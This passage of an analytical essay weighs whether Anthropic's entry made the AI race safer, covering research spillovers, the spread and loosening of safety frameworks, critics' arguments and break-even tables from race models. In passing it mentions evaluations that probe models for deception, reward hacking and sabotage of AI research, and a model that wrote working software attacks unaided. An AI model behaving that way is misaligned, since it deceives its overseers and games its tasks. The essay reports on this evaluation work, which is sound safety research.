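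Stein-Perlman (2024), who compiled the original version of the list in the *AI Safety Index*, calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. The counts are also incomplete. In a comment on his post, Arthur Conmy estimated that the mapping by Delaney and colleagues missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. None of these figures measures spillovers, which depend on whether other labs use the research.

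### What rivals have picked up

Petri, a set of automated alignment tests, is one of the easier tools to trace. An "auditor" model runs the tested model through simulated situations, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic released Petri as open source in October 2025 and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people at other labs would regard the results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

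The institute, however, is a government body, not a competitor. Anthropic did use its auditing agents, the line of work that led to Petri, in a joint exercise with OpenAI to look for problems such as reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). The exercise shows that the tool works on a rival's models, but not that a rival uses it when deciding whether to release a model.

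The evidence of adoption is stronger for filters. To meet its own rules on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. In the announcement of its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since added bioweapon classifiers "in a similar vein". It doesn't name the companies or claim that they used its methods. Such filters mostly reduce risk without slowing rivals down, and rivals with moderate enmity may give up that added safety to move faster.

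The influence of Anthropic's written constitutions is harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praise the company for publishing the principles its models should follow and the system prompts it gives them. The institute grades other companies on the same kind of openness, but it doesn't record whether any of them borrowed the idea or the training method from Anthropic.

Interpretability has spread widely and is the largest safety topic at the three conferences, with 657 papers. But labs don't all pursue it in the same way. In December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to more practical methods. A rival with its own experts chooses what to take from published work, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts. Some members of the institute's review panel also doubt how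 much any lab gains from these tools, because "detection is not prevention". A lab that finds a dangerous tendency in its model becomes safer only if it fixes the model or holds it back.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which predates Anthropic, shows how quickly a safety method can spread when customers like the result. It trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it for safety, as Delaney and colleagues note, but it also makes models more helpful, and chatbot makers now use it routinely. Techniques like this one are the most likely to reach the leading lab and also the most likely to speed up the race.

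### How safety frameworks spread and then loosened

The best-documented case of rivals following Anthropic is their adoption of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since done so, and add that these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticizes Anthropic's later changes but still credits it with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks.

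Of the eight rivals in the *AI Safety Index*, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published a safety framework so far. The institute also considers the existing frameworks weak, since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear rule about who can stop a release. Frameworks take little effort to write, so their spread is better evidence of visible safety than of real precautions.

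The promise to stop was the part most relevant to the race, and all four of the leading American labs have weakened it.

| Lab | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay release when safety procedures can't keep up (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
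| Google DeepMind | "Would" put development or release on hold | "May" do so in version 2.0, and no commitment in versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
| Meta | "Stop" at the critical threshold | "Develop with mitigations" |

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It is hard to tell who influenced whom, because OpenAI changed its policy ten months before that retreat, but Anthropic had already moved in the same direction. Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Its second let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the second version dates from October 2024, six months before OpenAI added a similar clause. Labs may have copied each other's exceptions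 as well as their safeguards, or they may all have reacted separately to the same pressure.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it dropped the pledge because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its policy, Anthropic argues that a careful lab that slows down alone lets less responsible labs take the lead and loses its ability to do safety research. This is the reasoning of the cautious leader in step one, whose safety level depends on its lead over the next lab. Likewise, Anthropic now promises to delay only while it has a significant lead.

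The episode also bears on whether a company can commit itself to restraint, since Anthropic was able to rewrite its promise after two and a half years. Williams and Freund had always thought a pause was unlikely. They also fault the old policy for giving Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher capability level, since doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance they prefer the new, honest version, and they point out that Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

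The revised policy also supports a race to the top. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that a competitor uses more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. If both keep their word, OpenAI will have matched an expensive practice as well as a document, and outsiders will be better able to check each lab's claims.

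Both companies have also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that each would slow or pause only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. No company has offered to stop first, as the race model predicts for labs that would all prefer a slower race.

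### Whether Anthropic made the race faster

By mid-2026 Anthropic had grown from a small lab following the leaders into one of the leaders. The Future of Life Institute judged its Mythos model the strongest available and called the company "arguably" the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, partly because of its emphasis on AI systems that improve AI. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance. In June Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, with added safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds.

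The same index gives Anthropic the highest overall safety grade of the nine companies, a C+, ahead of a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Robert Trager, whose safety-performance tradeoff model appeared in step three, was one of the seven reviewers. The two judgments don't conflict, since a lab can be more careful than its rivals and still force them to hurry. The gap in caution also looks modest. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ for preparing for the most extreme risks.

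In the race model, a leader's effect depends on how close the other labs are and how they respond, and a ranking of models doesn't show their response. The government later restricted OpenAI's Sol model much as it had restricted Fable 5, so OpenAI was clearly close behind. But labs that overtake each other every few months would produce the same sequence of releases whether or not any of them was hurrying because of Anthropic. Measuring the pressure would require knowing what OpenAI and Google DeepMind had planned before Anthropic's releases and how they changed those plans, including any tests they shortened, and neither company publishes that.

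Each month matters in Gan's model, as step four showed. If Anthropic's presence had brought the finish forward by half a year, the published research would have to contribute a lot to make up for the lost time, but almost any useful method would be enough to make up for a week.

### The critics' case and Anthropic's answer

Critics of Anthropic argue that its research has helped rivals far less than supporters claim. They observe that the large labs have shared very little alignment work with a direct use in products. The labs publish research on interpretability and model organisms, and early work on supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, but they mostly keep private the techniques that make a commercial model reliably do what customers and developers want. A complete solution to alignment would be among the most valuable things a company owned, so its rivals might never see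 it. If the critics are right, published research has done little to reduce how much speed labs give up for safety, and step two requires that reduction.

The incentives give some support for this. Delaney and colleagues note that safety research can also make systems more capable, so publishing it can put a company at a commercial disadvantage. They add that it is safer to keep some work on resisting attacks private, because attackers could use it. However, the largest category in their mapping was training on human feedback, which is directly useful in products, though Conmy thought they had defined that category very broadly. A commenter on Finke's analysis agreed that labs rarely share capability research but thought many were still good about publishing commercially useful safety work.

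The February 2026 change gives critics a further argument, because a lab meant to make its rivals more careful relaxed its main promise in response to competition from them. One reader of Finke's post went further, arguing that the world would be slightly safer if no AI company had a safety team, because the teams' work can't prevent human extinction and their absence would make it easier for campaigners to persuade governments to shut the companies down. On that view, even a large spillover is harmful because it makes a dangerous industry look responsible. None of the models in the earlier steps includes this effect.

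Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act together. It now says this mostly didn't happen. Its models pass quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that more powerful models are available before they finish.

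Among the benefits, Anthropic lists the frameworks at other companies, the laws that now require them, and its own bioweapon safeguards, which it says it could add alone at reasonable cost. It answers the charge of racing with the argument it used for dropping the pause pledge, about what a careful lab loses by falling behind. That argument is a prediction about what would happen without Anthropic, and the dispute depends on whether it is right.

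### What would have happened anyway

Some of Anthropic's safety research would have been done without the company. Its founders were already doing safety research at OpenAI and could have continued there. Google DeepMind published nearly twice as many safety papers as Anthropic in 2023, and OpenAI published slightly more than Anthropic in 2024. Universities add far more. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used 1,178 papers on safety and reliability to compare five AI companies with leading universities. Most of the recent growth in conference papers on safety comes from researchers with no link to the safety organisations and funders tracked in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, Ryan Greenblatt judged that research outside the labs had probably produced more safety progress in total than research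 inside them.

Anthropic's contribution may be larger in neglected areas. The conference count included only nine papers on control and five on model organisms, and Delaney and colleagues expected work on model organisms to progress slowly without outside funding. Anthropic's fellowship programme pays and supervises outside researchers on both topics. Some experiments need access to unreleased frontier models, which Anthropic says it gives to very few outsiders. This is a reason to have safety researchers inside a frontier lab, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ them too. Much interpretability research doesn't need the largest models, so academics could have done a good part of it.

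Without Anthropic's policy, safety frameworks would probably have come later, or in a different form. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading companies pledged to write them, and new laws now require something similar. Both came after Anthropic's policy, so they may be partly its effect rather than independent causes. Nobody can tell from the public record how much the policy contributed to them.

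How much AI companies would have raced without Anthropic is just as uncertain. OpenAI and DeepMind were competing before Anthropic existed, and Meta and xAI have also built frontier models. In an earlier period, Astral Codex Ten used the presence of other competitors to defend careful labs, arguing that pressure to slow down mostly affects companies that care about safety and passes the lead to less careful ones. The essay asks whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. It acknowledges that a longer delay, perhaps thirty years, might allow enough progress in alignment research to change the answer.

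Suppose the chance of disaster is 30% if an ordinary lab wins and 15% if the careful lab wins, and the careful lab wins one race in three. Its presence then lowers the average risk by 5 points, before counting any spillover or competitive pressure. Entry is worthwhile if the extra competition raises every lab's risk by less than that. In step one, a third lab added between 4 and 12 points, depending on enmity, so a founder could sincerely believe either that entry is worthwhile or that it isn't. The 15% figure also favors the careful lab, because the race model predicts that a careful lab in the lead cuts its precautions when a rival is close.

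### The evidence beside the break-even figures

We can make a rough guess at the spillover from paper counts by assuming that labs learn about safety in proportion to the number of papers they can read. Without Anthropic, the companies in the *AI Safety Index* would have published 81 papers instead of 127, so its entry would have made learning 1.57 times as fast. If half of Anthropic's papers would have appeared without it, the figure is 1.22. If the conference papers are a better measure of what labs can read, the figure is only 1.02, because 51 of those 2,328 papers are Anthropic's. Each lab also learns from its own private research, and counting that would bring all three figures closer to 1.

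| Quantity | Figure needed to break even | What the record shows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the speed rivals give up for safety | 25% with two incumbents, 17% with four | No estimate for any rival | Unknown |
| Risk that published methods remove for free | 11% at an enmity of 1, 44% at 0.5 | Some companies use bioweapon filters; nobody knows what share of all risk they remove | Unknown |
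| Speed of safety learning | 1.7 times | 1.02 to 1.57 times, from paper counts | Guessed |
| Chance that the leading lab adopts a method | Above one in nine, at an enmity of 1 | Rivals adopted frameworks; technical methods are hard to trace | Measured for frameworks, mostly unknown for methods |
| Rivals' own safety research | No large fall | 28 papers in 2024, 19 in 2025, 15 in five months of 2026 | Measured, but only for published work |
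| Matching of safety practice | A net reward of 0.25 per unit of safety, if the entrant publishes nothing | 11 companies followed with frameworks; four labs weakened their promises to pause | Measured on paper, unknown in practice |
| Added racing pressure | 8 to 22 points of risk to offset | Anthropic at the frontier in 2026; rivals' reactions not public | Guessed |
| Enmity between labs | Sets several of the figures above | No measurement | Unknown |

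The missing figures matter less if another lab would have entered in Anthropic's place. The last column of the next table gives the smallest chance of such a replacement at which Anthropic's entry makes the race no more dangerous on average. The figures are illustrative and assume that without Anthropic, either two incumbents race alone or an ordinary third lab joins them and publishes nothing.

| Model | Anthropic's effect | Chance of a replacement needed |
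|---|---|---|
| Race model, enmity 1 | Safety 5% cheaper for every lab | 84% |
| | Safety 10% cheaper | 67% |
| | Safety 20% cheaper | 26% |
| | Safety 25.3% cheaper or more | 0% |
| | 10% of remaining risk removed for free | 10% |
| | No research, but rivals see an enmity of only 0.25 | 25% |
| Race model, enmity 0.5 | 10% of remaining risk removed for free | Not enough even at 100% |
| Gan's model | Learning 1.02 times as fast | 96% |
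| | Learning 1.22 times as fast | 64% |
| | Learning 1.57 times as fast | 18% |

Both supporters and critics of Anthropic can find rows that fit their view. Someone who thinks a third serious competitor was nearly inevitable needs only a small spillover to conclude that Anthropic made the race safer. Someone who thinks the founders would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI, and that nobody else would have filled the gap, can reach that conclusion only if the spillover is larger than any figure derived from the paper counts. The row for an enmity of 0.5 is the exception, because there a weak free method makes the race more dangerous than if the third lab had published nothing.

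The break-even figures in both tables assume that only two labs were racing before Anthropic, except for the 17% in the first table, which assumes four. If Meta and xAI had entered anyway, Anthropic would have been the fifth lab and would have added much less pressure. The extra risk is about 3 points in the race model at an enmity of 1 and zero in the main version of Gan's model, where even a small amount of useful research would make Anthropic's entry reduce risk overall. But if each lab's systems bring their own chance of disaster, a fifth lab's research has to make up for that as well.
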